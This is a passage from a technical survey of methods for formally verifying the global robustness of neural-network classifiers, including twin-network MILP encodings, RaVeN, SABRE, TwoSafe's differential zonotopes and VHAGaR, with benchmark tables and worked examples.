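| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 1,416 | – | – | 4.8 h | at least 0.347 | 0.578 |
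| 3,872 | – | – | 3.3 h | at least 0.453 | 0.874 |
| 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

On the four networks small enough to solve exactly, the certified bound is about 13% to 40% above the exact value. The largest of these has 32 neurons, and neither exact method, Reluplex or MILP, finished the 64-neuron network within a day. The exact MILP was much faster than Reluplex, and on networks with up to 16 neurons it was slightly faster than the approximate algorithm.

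For the larger networks, Wang and colleagues used an adversarial attack on the images in the dataset to search for large output changes. The true maximum lies between the largest change the attack found and the certified bound. On the largest network, the bound is almost three times the attack's result, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from a loose bound rather than a weak attack. A later version of the algorithm replaces the MILP solver with bound propagation on a graphics processor. It certified each of the three MNIST networks within three hours and narrowed the gap by 9% to 60%.

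A bound on an output is useful when the output is a physical quantity. In a simulated cruise-control system, a convolutional network estimates the distance to the car in front from camera images of 24 by 48 pixels. A separate analysis of the controller shows that the car stays safe if the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The network's largest error on the dataset was 0.0730, and the algorithm certified that changing each pixel by at most 2/255 shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. The sum is 0.1298, which is within the limit.

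In simulations with attacked images, the error stayed within 0.14 at a perturbation of 2/255 but exceeded it at 5/255, and the car reached unsafe states at 10/255. The safety argument is only partly a proof, because the 0.0730 comes from a finite set of images. The network's error could be larger on an unperturbed image unlike those in the dataset.

### Combining differences with phases

The difference rule ignores where z and z′ lie. If a verifier knows the phases of a ReLU in both copies, it can compute Δh exactly:

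| First copy | Second copy | Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | Δz |
| Active | Inactive | z |
| Inactive | Active | −z′ |

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) presents a verifier called RaVeN that uses both kinds of information. RaVeN first runs an existing single-network analysis on each copy, which gives a range for every neuron and settles some phases. Where a phase remains open, it bounds Δh both by combining the separate relaxations of h and h′ and by applying the difference rule, then keeps the tighter bound. In one of the paper's examples, the separate relaxations allow a difference of 20.625 between two ReLU outputs, while the difference rule allows 6.

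RaVeN tracks differences with a method called *DiffPoly*. For each neuron, it stores linear expressions that bound z, z′ and Δz in terms of earlier neurons and their differences, along with numerical bounds. To bound a difference deep in the network, DiffPoly replaces each term in its expression with that term's own bound, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. This *back-substitution* accounts for effects that partly cancel, so in the example from Wang and colleagues it would reduce the bound on Δh1 − Δh2 from 0.3 to 0.25. In the small network nothing cancels, and back-substitution gives an upper bound of 4(Δx1 − Δx2) + 0.4 on the change in margin, which is again at most 0.8.

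RaVeN then passes the linear constraints from all layers to a MILP solver. Only the condition on the outputs uses integer variables, so the number of these variables does not grow with the network. This makes RaVeN fast, but it is incomplete because it relaxes every unstable ReLU and never splits any.

RaVeN's bounds based on the sign of Δz are the same two lines that Wang and colleagues use in their 2023 summary, and Fukuda and colleagues also trace them to the twin-network encoding. Banerjee and colleagues say that RaVeN is more precise than that encoding because it adds these bounds, but if it is more precise, the phase table and back-substitution are more likely reasons.

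The experiments in the RaVeN paper concern other properties that involve several runs of a network, mainly resistance to a *universal perturbation*, a single change that an attacker adds to every image in a batch. RaVeN computes a lower bound on the share of images the network still classifies correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 60,000 parameters and a perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel, this bound averaged 37% over batches of five images, compared with 15% without the difference constraints. RaVeN took 8.4 seconds per batch. Two strong branch-and-bound verifiers that checked each image separately had lower bounds and took longer: MNBaB reached 25% in 23 seconds, and α,β-CROWN reached 16% in 40 seconds. On the largest network, with 2.5 million parameters, RaVeN took about three minutes per batch.

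These numbers show that difference constraints can help a lot, but the task is easier than verifying global robustness. Every image receives the same perturbation, so the difference between two inputs is a known constant. Each input also stays close to a given image.

DiffPoly is incomplete, so it can fail to prove a property that holds. One test checked whether a network's predicted house price always moves in the right direction when one feature increases. A verifier designed for this property, monotonicity, proved it for all 98 test houses. DiffPoly alone took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.25, but proved it for only 95 or 96 houses, depending on the size of the change. It would have returned "unknown" for the rest.

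### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Marabou and MILP solvers split on the phase of one ReLU in one copy. SABRE, built by Fukuda and colleagues, instead splits on whether Δz is positive or negative. In the positive case Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and in the negative case between Δz and 0. Each case covers one of the two triangles exactly, so the split removes the extra area enclosed by the two lines. If l = −u, this is half of the area they enclose.

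SABRE starts with RaVeN's bounds on the output difference. If the bounds show that the difference is always within δ, the property holds. Otherwise, the linear program returns a pair of inputs that seems to violate the property, and SABRE runs both inputs through the real network. If the violation is real, the property does not hold. If it is spurious, SABRE chooses a neuron, creates one subproblem with Δz ≥ 0 and one with Δz ≤ 0, and repeats the procedure on each. SABRE has proved the property once no subproblems are left.

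Swapping the two copies reverses the sign of every difference, so the two subproblems of the first split are mirror images. A verifier could therefore drop one of them, although SABRE's published algorithm checks both. In a small example in the paper, a phase split gives an output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while a sign split gives −0.067 to 0.15. The sign-split range is doubtful because two mirror-image subproblems must together give a symmetric range. It presumably describes only one of them.

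SABRE chooses the neuron using the *dual* of the linear program, which assigns each constraint a multiplier that measures how strongly it affects the bound on the output. One backward pass through the network gives all the multipliers, and the bound becomes a sum with separate terms for each neuron. SABRE estimates how much a neuron's terms would change if the sign of its difference were known, and picks the neuron with the greatest estimated improvement. This estimate takes little computation because the numbers are already available. Earlier verifiers choose phase splits for local robustness in the same way.

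Sign splits cannot always tighten the bound as far as phase splits can, because even when the sign of every Δz is known, each Δh can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δz. Suppose y_A − y_B is added to the small network as an extra output. Since Δz2 = −Δz1, a single split settles both signs. But in the case Δz1 ≥ 0, the constraints still allow y_A to rise by 4·Δz1 while y_B falls by 4·Δz1, so the bound remains 0.8. SABRE therefore cannot prove the output property for any δ from 0.4 up to 0.8, even though the property holds. Phase splits in both copies eventually lower the bound to 0.4. Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that SABRE is incomplete, but they expect sign splits to achieve more than phase splits within a limited time.

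Fukuda and colleagues tested this on 817 problems, with time limits of seven minutes for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu), ten minutes for MNIST, and 30 minutes to two hours for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. Every method ran RaVeN first, so the table lists how many problems each solved beyond those RaVeN had solved. For comparison, they ran sign splits on randomly chosen neurons and two methods based on phase splits. One of these scores neurons from a single copy, and the other uses SABRE's dual.

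| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by random sign splits | Added by phase splits (single-copy score / SABRE's dual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 44 | 12 / 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 23 / 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 11 | 6 / 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 28 / 31 |
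| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 24 / 23 |

SABRE beat both phase-splitting methods on four of the five benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, even random sign splits solved more than three times as many problems as the better phase-splitting method. But on GTSRB, random sign splits did worse than phase splits, so SABRE's lead there depends on how it chooses neurons. RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems (39%) and left the rest undecided.

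CIFAR-10 is the exception, mainly at the smallest distance. At ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems beyond those RaVeN solved, while each phase-splitting method solved 16. At 2/256, the three methods were close, and at 3/256 SABRE solved 8 and the others 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that this is because knowing the signs of the differences helps little when ε, and therefore the differences, are small, and because the CIFAR-10 network has more unstable ReLUs than the other convolutional networks.

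The first explanation fits the geometry of the relaxation, since the error that a sign split removes shrinks with the range of Δz, while the error from an unknown phase may stay large. The second fits less well with another experiment, in which SABRE's advantage grew as more ReLUs became unstable. The experiment varied how many inputs could change on 45 problems. When an eighth of the inputs could change, about 17 of 2,068 ReLUs were unstable on average, and all three methods solved between 39 and 41 problems. When all inputs could change, 406 ReLUs were unstable, and SABRE solved 24 problems while the two phase-splitting methods solved 15 and 17.

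Fukuda and colleagues also searched for the largest ε that each method could certify. SABRE did best on average, and on many ACAS Xu and fully connected MNIST problems it certified a positive ε where no other method did. On GTSRB, SABRE certified a larger ε than the single-copy phase-splitting method on five problems and a smaller one on five others. A tool could use both kinds of split, but Fukuda and colleagues leave open how it should decide when to switch.

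The image problems are also far from global. Both inputs must lie in a small box around one seed image, where each pixel may vary by at most 2/256 to 12/256, and the two inputs may differ by at most 1/256 to 3/256. A proof covers only the close pairs in that box. The ACAS Xu domains are wider because they come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark. The paper does not state δ for the benchmark problems, so readers cannot tell what bound on the output change SABRE certified.

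### From output bounds to classes

The twin-network algorithm and SABRE both bound how far an output can move. Neither has a condition on the class or the confidence, so a user who wants to know whether the class can change has to convert the result. The user can do this with the 2δ rule, replacing 2δ with the sum of the two logits' individual bounds.

For the MNIST network with 1,416 neurons, the two reported bounds are 0.578 and 0.572, so a lead of 1.15 is enough. For the network with 5,824 neurons, they are 1.521 and 1.175, so the required lead is about 2.70, which a confidence above 0.94 guarantees over every rival. Wang and colleagues report similar trends for the other eight outputs. If none of those outputs has a bound above 1.521, the asymmetric confidence property would hold at ε = 2/255 for τ from roughly 0.95 upwards. This threshold is slightly higher than 0.94 because both classes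 in a pair could have a bound of 1.521.

Bounding each logit difference as an extra output, as with y_A − y_B above, can lower the required lead, but ten classes require 45 such differences. Even then, the bound covers the largest change anywhere in the domain, including at inputs where the network's confidence is low and a confidence property would allow the class to change. TwoSafe avoids this by tracking differences with *differential zonotopes* and adding the class and confidence conditions to its linear programs.

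## Proving class agreement with paired zonotopes

Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe in 2026. It describes the possible values in each copy with a *zonotope*, a shape that takes little computation to pass through a network. To bound the difference between the copies, it adapts a method from VeryDiff, a tool for comparing two networks on the same input. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff. Most of the new work in TwoSafe is making that method handle two different inputs.

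### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors, its *generators*. Every point in it is the centre plus each generator multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1, and the factors vary independently. The unit square, for example, has the centre (0.5, 0.5) and the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). With e1 and e2 for the factors, its points are

x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2

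A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. It multiplies the centre and each generator by the weights and adds the biases to the centre. In the small two-input network, the values entering the ReLUs are

z1 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 and z2 = −0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2

The sum of the absolute coefficients is the farthest a value can move from its centre, so z1 and z2 both range from −1 to 1. Because they use the same factors, the zonotope also preserves the relation z1 + z2 = 0, which two separate ranges would lose.

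If the bounds fix a ReLU's phase, its output is either zero or a copy of its input, and the zonotope stays exact. For an unstable ReLU with bounds l < 0 < u, the graph of the function lies between two parallel lines with slope λ = u/(u − l). The zonotope follows the line halfway between them and adds a generator, with a factor of its own, to cover the error:

h = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, where μ = −λl/2

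For l = −1 and u = 1, λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, so the first ReLU of the small network gives

h1 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3

This allows h1 to fall to −0.5, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. On a graph of h against z, the allowed region is a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle relaxation. In return, the verifier needs only matrix arithmetic to pass a zonotope through a layer, with no optimization problem to solve. (The worked example in the TwoSafe paper uses 0.5 where this formula gives 0.25. Its result is still sound, but the output range is 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 2.5, for a network whose true range is 0 to 2.)

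### The differential zonotope

VeryDiff typically compares a network with a pruned version of it, from which engineers have removed weights to reduce the computation it needs. It passes one zonotope through each network, along with a third, the *differential zonotope*, which bounds the difference between corresponding neurons. All three share their factors, so one choice of factors determines a value in each network and the difference between them. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero.

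If a layer has weights W1 and biases b1 in the first network and W2 and b2 in the second, the difference after it is exactly

Δz = W1·Δh + (W1 − W2)·h′ + (b1 − b2)

For two copies of one network, this reduces to the familiar Δz = W·Δh.

At a ReLU, each network can be active, inactive or unstable, which gives nine combinations. When both phases are known, they determine Δh exactly, as in RaVeN. When one side is inactive and the other unstable, Δh is the output of the unstable side, or its negative, and VeryDiff already has a zonotope for that output. The other three combinations need a new generator. If the first network is unstable and the second active, then

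Δh = ReLU(z) − z′ = Δz + ReLU(−z)

and VeryDiff encloses ReLU(−z) between two parallel lines. If both are unstable, VeryDiff applies the difference rule and draws parallel lines around the possible values of Δh. When the range of Δz is symmetric around zero, these are the same two lines as in the twin-network encoding.

For two identical networks, the differential zonotope stays exactly zero through every layer. Subtracting one network's zonotope from the other's would not give zero, because each unstable ReLU adds an error with a separate factor in each network.

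However, Teuber and colleagues found that tight bounds on the difference between two networks did not help prove that the networks always return the same class. Suppose that class A's score exceeds class B's by m in the first network, and that this lead can differ by at most d between the networks. A's lead in the second network is then at least m − d. If the property only requires A to win in the first network, m can be close to zero, which makes m − d negative, so the bound does not prove that A wins in the second. If the property requires a lead above d in the first network, A must beat B in the second network too.

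Teuber and colleagues therefore required a minimum confidence from the first network, which they translated into a lead of the top logit over the others. On particle-classification networks from CERN, VeryDiff certified 327% more queries for this property than α,β-CROWN, with a median speedup of more than 300 times on the queries both solved. The confidence properties for global robustness also require such a lead, so differential zonotopes can help there too.

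### Encodings that fail

A robustness query compares identical networks on different inputs, so the three starting zonotopes must describe every allowed pair of inputs. Athavale and colleagues work through the obvious ways to do this for a single input component between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1.

| Encoding | x | x′ | Δx | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared factor | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 | 0.1·e2 | x and x′ are always equal |
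| Independent inputs | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 | 0.5 + 0.5·e2 | 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 | Δx ranges from −1 to 1 |
| Independent inputs and difference | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 | 0.5 + 0.5·e2 | 0.1·e3 | Δx has no link to x or x′ |
| Shifted second input | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 | 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.1·e2 | −0.1·e2 | x′ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 |

The shared factor is unsound because two of the zonotopes describe only equal inputs, even though the differential zonotope has the right range. The verifier would therefore not cover the pair 0 and 0.1, which is within the distance limit, and could declare a network robust when it is not.

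Treating the two inputs as independent is sound, but it makes the range of their difference ten times too wide. A linear program could restore the distance limit at the end, but the analysis would already have used the wide range at every ReLU.

Giving the difference its own factor corrects its range but prevents effects from cancelling. The rule for a ReLU that is unstable in one copy and active in the other produces expressions such as Δx − 0.5·x. With this encoding, that expression ranges from −0.6 to 0.1, but for real pairs it ranges only from −0.55 to 0.05.

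The shifted second input is also sound, but it can leave the domain, so the verifier might report a spurious violation at x = 0 and x′ = −0.1. Reducing the shared coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps x′ inside the domain, but x then only ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, so a proof would not cover inputs near the edges.

### The halo encoding

The encoding that Athavale and colleagues adopted gives the two inputs one shared factor p and a private factor each, a and b:

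x = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·a

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·p + 0.05·b

Δx = 0.05·a − 0.05·b

The shared factor sets a common position between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input can lie up to 0.05 to either side of it. Athavale and colleagues call this region a halo and the construction a *differential halo zonotope*. In general, the shared coefficient is ε/2 less than half the width of the domain, and the private coefficients are ε/2.

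This describes exactly the allowed pairs. The two inputs can differ by at most 0.1, and neither can leave the domain because 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Conversely, any two inputs between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.1 apart can be described this way. Their midpoint is within 0.05 of both, so it can serve as the common position if it lies between 0.05 and 0.95. If the midpoint is below 0.05, both inputs lie between 0 and 0.1, so 0.05 is close enough to both to serve instead. If it is above 0.95, then 0.95 works for the same reason. Athavale and colleagues also checked the proof in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step.

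With this encoding, Δx − 0.5·x has its true range, −0.55 to 0.05. If a network has several inputs, each input gets its own three factors, so the domain must be a box and the distance limit applies to each input separately, as in the l_∞ norm.

The differential zonotope stops being exact at the first unstable ReLU. In the small network with ε = 0.05, it bounds the change in y_A − y_B by 0.8, which is no better than the plain difference rule. Subtracting the two copies' zonotopes would give a bound of 4.4.

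### One linear program per pair of classes

TwoSafe keeps a queue of zonotope triples to check, which starts with only the triple for the whole domain. It takes a triple from the queue, passes it through the network, and solves a linear program for each ordered pair of different classes j and k. The unknowns are the factors, each between −1 and 1. Linear constraints encode the confidence conditions and require class j to win in the first copy and class k in the second. Another constraint sets the first copy's logits minus the second copy's equal to the difference given by the differential zonotope.

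If the program has no solution, no input pair in this triple violates the property with classes j and k. The program has no integer variables, so it is much easier to solve than a MILP.

In the small network, a symmetric violation with required lead t requires y_A − y_B to be at least t in one copy and at most −t in the other. These values differ by at least 2t, which is impossible if t exceeds 0.4. TwoSafe's method therefore proves the symmetric property for τ above about 0.599 without splitting. An asymmetric violation only requires a difference of t, so that threshold is still about 0.690. The true thresholds are 0.550 for the symmetric property and 0.599 for the asymmetric one, and the verifier has to split to get closer to them.

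To save time, TwoSafe records which class pairs it has already excluded. It also starts with a smaller program that leaves out the conditions on the second copy, and solves the full program only if class k could still win in the smaller one. When the full program has a solution, TwoSafe runs the corresponding inputs through the real network. If they violate the property, the search ends. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the triple and puts both halves back in the queue. If the queue empties, the property holds.

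### Splitting without losing pairs

Verifiers for a single network often cut the input domain in half and check each half separately. With two inputs, this would miss close pairs on opposite sides of the cut, such as 0.48 and 0.52 when the cut is at 0.5.

TwoSafe splits the range of a factor instead. In the example with ε = 0.1, one half restricts p to between −1 and 0, so the common position lies between 0.05 and 0.5 and the inputs between 0 and 0.55. In the other half, the inputs lie between 0.45 and 1. The halves overlap, and both contain the pair 0.48 and 0.52. In the zonotope, a split halves one generator and moves the centre by half that generator's original length, in opposite directions for the two halves. Athavale and colleagues checked in Isabelle that every pair in the original triple is in at least one half.

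Splitting a shared factor p cannot narrow the starting difference, which does not depend on p. It helps by confining both inputs to a smaller region, where the bounds fix more ReLU phases. Splitting a private factor, a or b, narrows the difference directly. It can also give the two copies different ranges. A ReLU can be unstable in one copy and active in the other only when these ranges differ.

TwoSafe estimates how strongly each factor influences the outputs and splits the one with the highest estimate. Because private generators are usually much smaller than shared ones, it first scales the estimates to make them comparable. It never splits on ReLU phases. Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee completeness for VeryDiff because it splits only the input space. TwoSafe likewise returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

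### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues found no standard benchmark for global robustness, so they took four networks from earlier work on verification.

| Network | Task | Inputs | ReLUs | Classes | Range of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Predict who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 2 | −1 to 1 |
| LHC | Classify particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider | 16 | 80 | 5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
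| ACAS Xu | Recommend manoeuvres that avoid collisions between aircraft | 5 | 300 | 5 | Part of the domain |
| HAR | Recognise activities such as walking or standing from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 6 | −1 to 1 |

For comparison, they took the tool that Athavale and colleagues built on Marabou in 2024, extended it to the symmetric property, and ran it. Both tools ran on a 64-core processor with 32 GB of memory and a two-hour limit per query. In the results below, a time on its own means the tool proved the property.

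| Network | ε | τ | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric | 2024 tool, asymmetric / symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.34 s | 2.02 s | 2.21 s / 1.97 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.45 s | 1.99 s | 2.00 s / 2.32 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | timeout | timeout | spurious / spurious |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s | spurious / spurious |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.70 s | 38 s | spurious / spurious |
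| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.35 s | 5.4 s | timeout / timeout |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s | timeout / spurious |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s | timeout / spurious |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s | timeout / timeout |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.4 s | 10 to 12 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 6.3 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s | out of memory |
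| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s | out of memory |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s | out of memory |

On the Law network, the two tools are about equally fast. On the three larger networks, the 2024 tool returned no correct verdicts in 36 runs, while TwoSafe decided 24 of the 36.

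Part of that gap comes from the older tool's softmax approximation, and HAR has six classes, which exceeds its stated limit of five. The timeouts on ACAS Xu also reflect the size of the search, since Marabou must handle 600 ReLUs across the two copies. The evaluation didn't include another verifier, such as Marabou with the simpler linear confidence condition, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the zonotopes.

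The paper lists ten of the older tool's counterexamples as spurious. Athavale and colleagues describe a manual check of the five where TwoSafe had proved the property. They describe no check of the other five, which are all from LHC at settings where TwoSafe timed out. Even if those five are spurious, the property could still fail at those settings on another pair of inputs.

### How the threshold and the distance affect the cost

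Raising τ usually makes a proof faster, because the required lead grows and the bound on the difference can be looser. For the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. Each split took a similar time, about 0.05 and 0.04 seconds, so nearly all of the extra time came from the number of splits. Some of the fastest proofs took longer at a higher τ. On LHC, the asymmetric proof took 0.70 seconds at τ = 0.9 and 2.35 seconds at τ = 0.99.

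A larger ε widens the private generators, so the copies can differ more. The HAR results show the combined effect of ε and τ clearly, because TwoSafe completed every HAR proof without a split. At ε = 0.01, it proved the symmetric property at τ = 0.9, where the two leads add up to 4.4, but not at 0.8, where they add up to 2.8. It proved the asymmetric property at τ = 0.99, where the single lead is 4.6, but not at 0.9, where it is 2.2. These results would fit a bound between 2.8 and 4.4 on how much the difference between two logits can change. At ε = 0.001, a bound about a tenth as large would explain why TwoSafe proved even the asymmetric property at τ = 0.6, which requires a lead of 0.41.

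On LHC and HAR, the symmetric proofs took longer than the asymmetric ones at the same settings. This is odd because the symmetric linear programs have all the constraints of the asymmetric ones plus stricter conditions on the second copy, so they should be at least as easy to refute. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which presumably comes from the implementation. Since the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, the 0.70-second asymmetric proof at τ = 0.9 on LHC also establishes the symmetric property, which took 38 seconds to prove directly.

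### Open cases and limits

TwoSafe left 12 of its 40 runs undecided, eight of them for the asymmetric property. In one of those eight, on HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, it ran out of memory, but it found a counterexample to the symmetric property at the same settings. The network assigns the two inputs in that counterexample different classes, both with confidence above 0.6, so they also violate the asymmetric property.

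The other 11 remain open. TwoSafe tests only the candidate counterexamples that its linear programs produce and does not run a separate attack on the network. Athavale and colleagues list a better search for counterexamples as future work.

A robustness proof is vacuous if the network never exceeds the confidence threshold in the region. TwoSafe has no dedicated search for inputs above the threshold, but it runs the network on the centres of its zonotopes and checks the confidence there. These checks found sufficiently confident inputs for Law, LHC and HAR, but not for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu proofs, which took up to 168,798 splits, may therefore be vacuous.

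The ACAS Xu region is also only part of the input space. Two of the five inputs vary over an interval of length 1, and the other three over intervals of length 0.08 or less. A proof there covers all close pairs in that region and none outside it.

The success on HAR, the largest network, depends partly on how the network was trained. Its developers used L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, pushing many weights towards zero. According to Athavale and colleagues, this kind of training also makes other verification problems easier. They did not test a version of HAR trained without L1 regularisation. The number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to what TwoSafe can handle, since ACAS Xu has 200 fewer than HAR and still needed thousands of splits.

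None of the four networks classifies images. HAR comes closest in number of inputs, with 561 compared with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Each HAR input ranges from −1 to 1, and the larger of the network's two distance limits is 0.01. That is 1/200 of the range, or slightly more than one grey level in an 8-bit image.

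## Image classifiers: what has been proved and what stands in the way

The two-copy query for an image classifier is larger than for any of the four networks that TwoSafe handled. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. In 2024, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested convolutional networks, whose first layers apply the same small grid of weights all over the image. Under the l_∞ norm, three of these networks lead to queries of the following sizes:

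| | MNIST, smaller | MNIST, larger | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in one copy | 550 | 2,077 | 664 |
| Input variables in both copies | 1,568 | 1,568 | 6,144 |
| Inequalities for the distance limit | 1,568 | 1,568 | 6,144 |
| Phase variables in both copies | up to 1,100 | up to 4,154 | up to 1,328 |

As in other global queries, bounds usually fix few of these phases in advance. Splitting the inputs doesn't help much either, because halving the range of every pixel once creates 2^784 pieces. Each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes needs a query of this size. At three hours per query, that is up to 270 hours of solving, although the queries can run in parallel.

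Even local robustness takes an exact solver a long time to check. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to check it on a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 MNIST test images. They don't state the ε they used. At this rate, checking the full test set of 10,000 images one after another would take about 36 days.

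### The smallest margin that guarantees robustness

The verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built is called VHAGaR, short for "Verifier of Hazardous Attacks for proving Global Robustness". It takes a class c and a type of perturbation, and computes the smallest margin δ for which the following property holds:

for all x and every allowed amount e: margin_c(x) ≥ δ implies class(P(x, e)) = c

Here margin_c(x) is the margin of class c at x, and P(x, e) is the image after a perturbation of amount e. Only the original image needs a large margin, so this is the asymmetric confidence property with the threshold on the margin. A *targeted* version rules out the prediction changing to one particular class. It suits a designer who can accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

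Like the earlier two-copy queries, VHAGaR's MILP searches for violations. It maximizes the margin at which the perturbation can still change the class, and the smallest safe margin lies just above this maximum. In the small two-input network with ε = 0.05, the maximum is 0.4, because (0.55, 0.45) has that margin and can be perturbed to (0.5, 0.5), where the classes tie.

The small network's largest margin on any input is 4, so the bound is 10% of that maximum. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report their results as percentages of this kind, which have the advantage of staying the same if the last layer's weights are doubled. A bound of 0% means that the perturbation never changes the class, while a bound of 100% means that it can change the class of even the image with the largest margin, so the guarantee covers no images.

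The solver, Gurobi, computes lower and upper bounds on the maximum. Each violating pair it finds gives a lower bound. The upper bound is the largest margin that the relaxed versions of the remaining subproblems allow. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the solver. If they are 23% and 44%, every image with a margin above 44% is robust, and at least one image with a margin of 23% is not. Margins between the two remain undecided. Marabou needs a series of queries to narrow down the same maximum.

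### Perturbations and the relations they create

VHAGaR supports the l_∞ limit and six other perturbations. A change in *brightness* adds the same amount to every pixel, and a change in *contrast* multiplies every pixel by the same factor. An *occlusion* blackens a square, while a *patch* can change each pixel in a square separately. The last two shift the image or rotate it by a fixed angle. For each of these six, constraints describing the perturbation replace the distance limit.

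Many of these perturbations leave some neurons with equal or ordered values in the two copies, and VHAGaR adds these relations to the MILP. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4 by 4 image whose top left pixel turns black. The network has four convolutional ReLUs, each of which reads a separate 2 by 2 block, followed by two more ReLUs. Three of the four blocks don't contain the changed pixel, so their ReLUs have the same value and phase in both copies. The fourth ReLU has a positive weight on that pixel, so its value cannot be larger in the second copy than in the first.

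The order carries over to the next layer. If a ReLU has a positive weight on the changed neuron, its value is no larger in the second copy than in the first. If the weight is negative, its value is no smaller. In both cases, the ReLU cannot be active in the copy where its value is smaller and inactive in the other. Each of the three ordered pairs therefore has three possible phase combinations instead of four, and each of the three equal pairs has two. Together, the 12 ReLUs in the two copies have at most 3³ · 2³ = 216 phase combinations instead of 4,096.

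When a neuron's inputs push its value in different directions, this simple propagation fails, so VHAGaR compares the neuron's ranges in the two copies. If the ranges overlap, it may solve a small optimization problem to determine whether one value is always at least as large as the other. Unlike the twin-network encoding, which bounds the difference between the two values, VHAGaR records only which one is larger. These relations hold for every real pair, so the MILP remains exact.

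This technique helps little under the l_∞ limit because each pixel can become lighter or darker, so the difference at a first-layer neuron can have either sign. The published algorithm stops at the first layer where it finds no relation, which for l_∞ queries will usually be the network's first layer.

The published rule for brightness seems to have a gap. It adds up a first-layer neuron's weights and uses the sign of the sum to decide whether brightening raises or lowers the neuron's value. This is right if every pixel changes by the same amount, but the paper also limits pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a white pixel cannot get brighter. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 on two pixels with values 1 and 0.5. Brightening both by 0.2 would raise the neuron's value by 0.2 if there were no limit, but because the first pixel is already at 1, only the second changes and the value falls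 by 0.2. A tool that applied both the rule and the limit could exclude real violations, and the paper doesn't explain how the implementation avoids this.

### An attack without a given image

An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a perturbation that changes the class of a given image. VHAGaR's *hyper-adversarial attack* changes the image as well. It starts from 10,000 images with a wide range of margins, taken from a dataset and from random noise. It repeatedly adjusts the images and their perturbations to raise the margins of the unperturbed images while moving the perturbed ones into the target class. In a small example from the paper, six images start with margins from 1 to 6 and all end at 2, the largest margin at which a perturbation can still move an image into the target class.

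The best pair the attack found gives Gurobi a lower bound from the start, which lets Gurobi discard any subproblem that cannot exceed it. Gurobi also receives a suggested starting phase for each ReLU that has the same phase in more than 95% of the pairs the attack found. A poor suggestion can slow Gurobi but cannot make its answer wrong.

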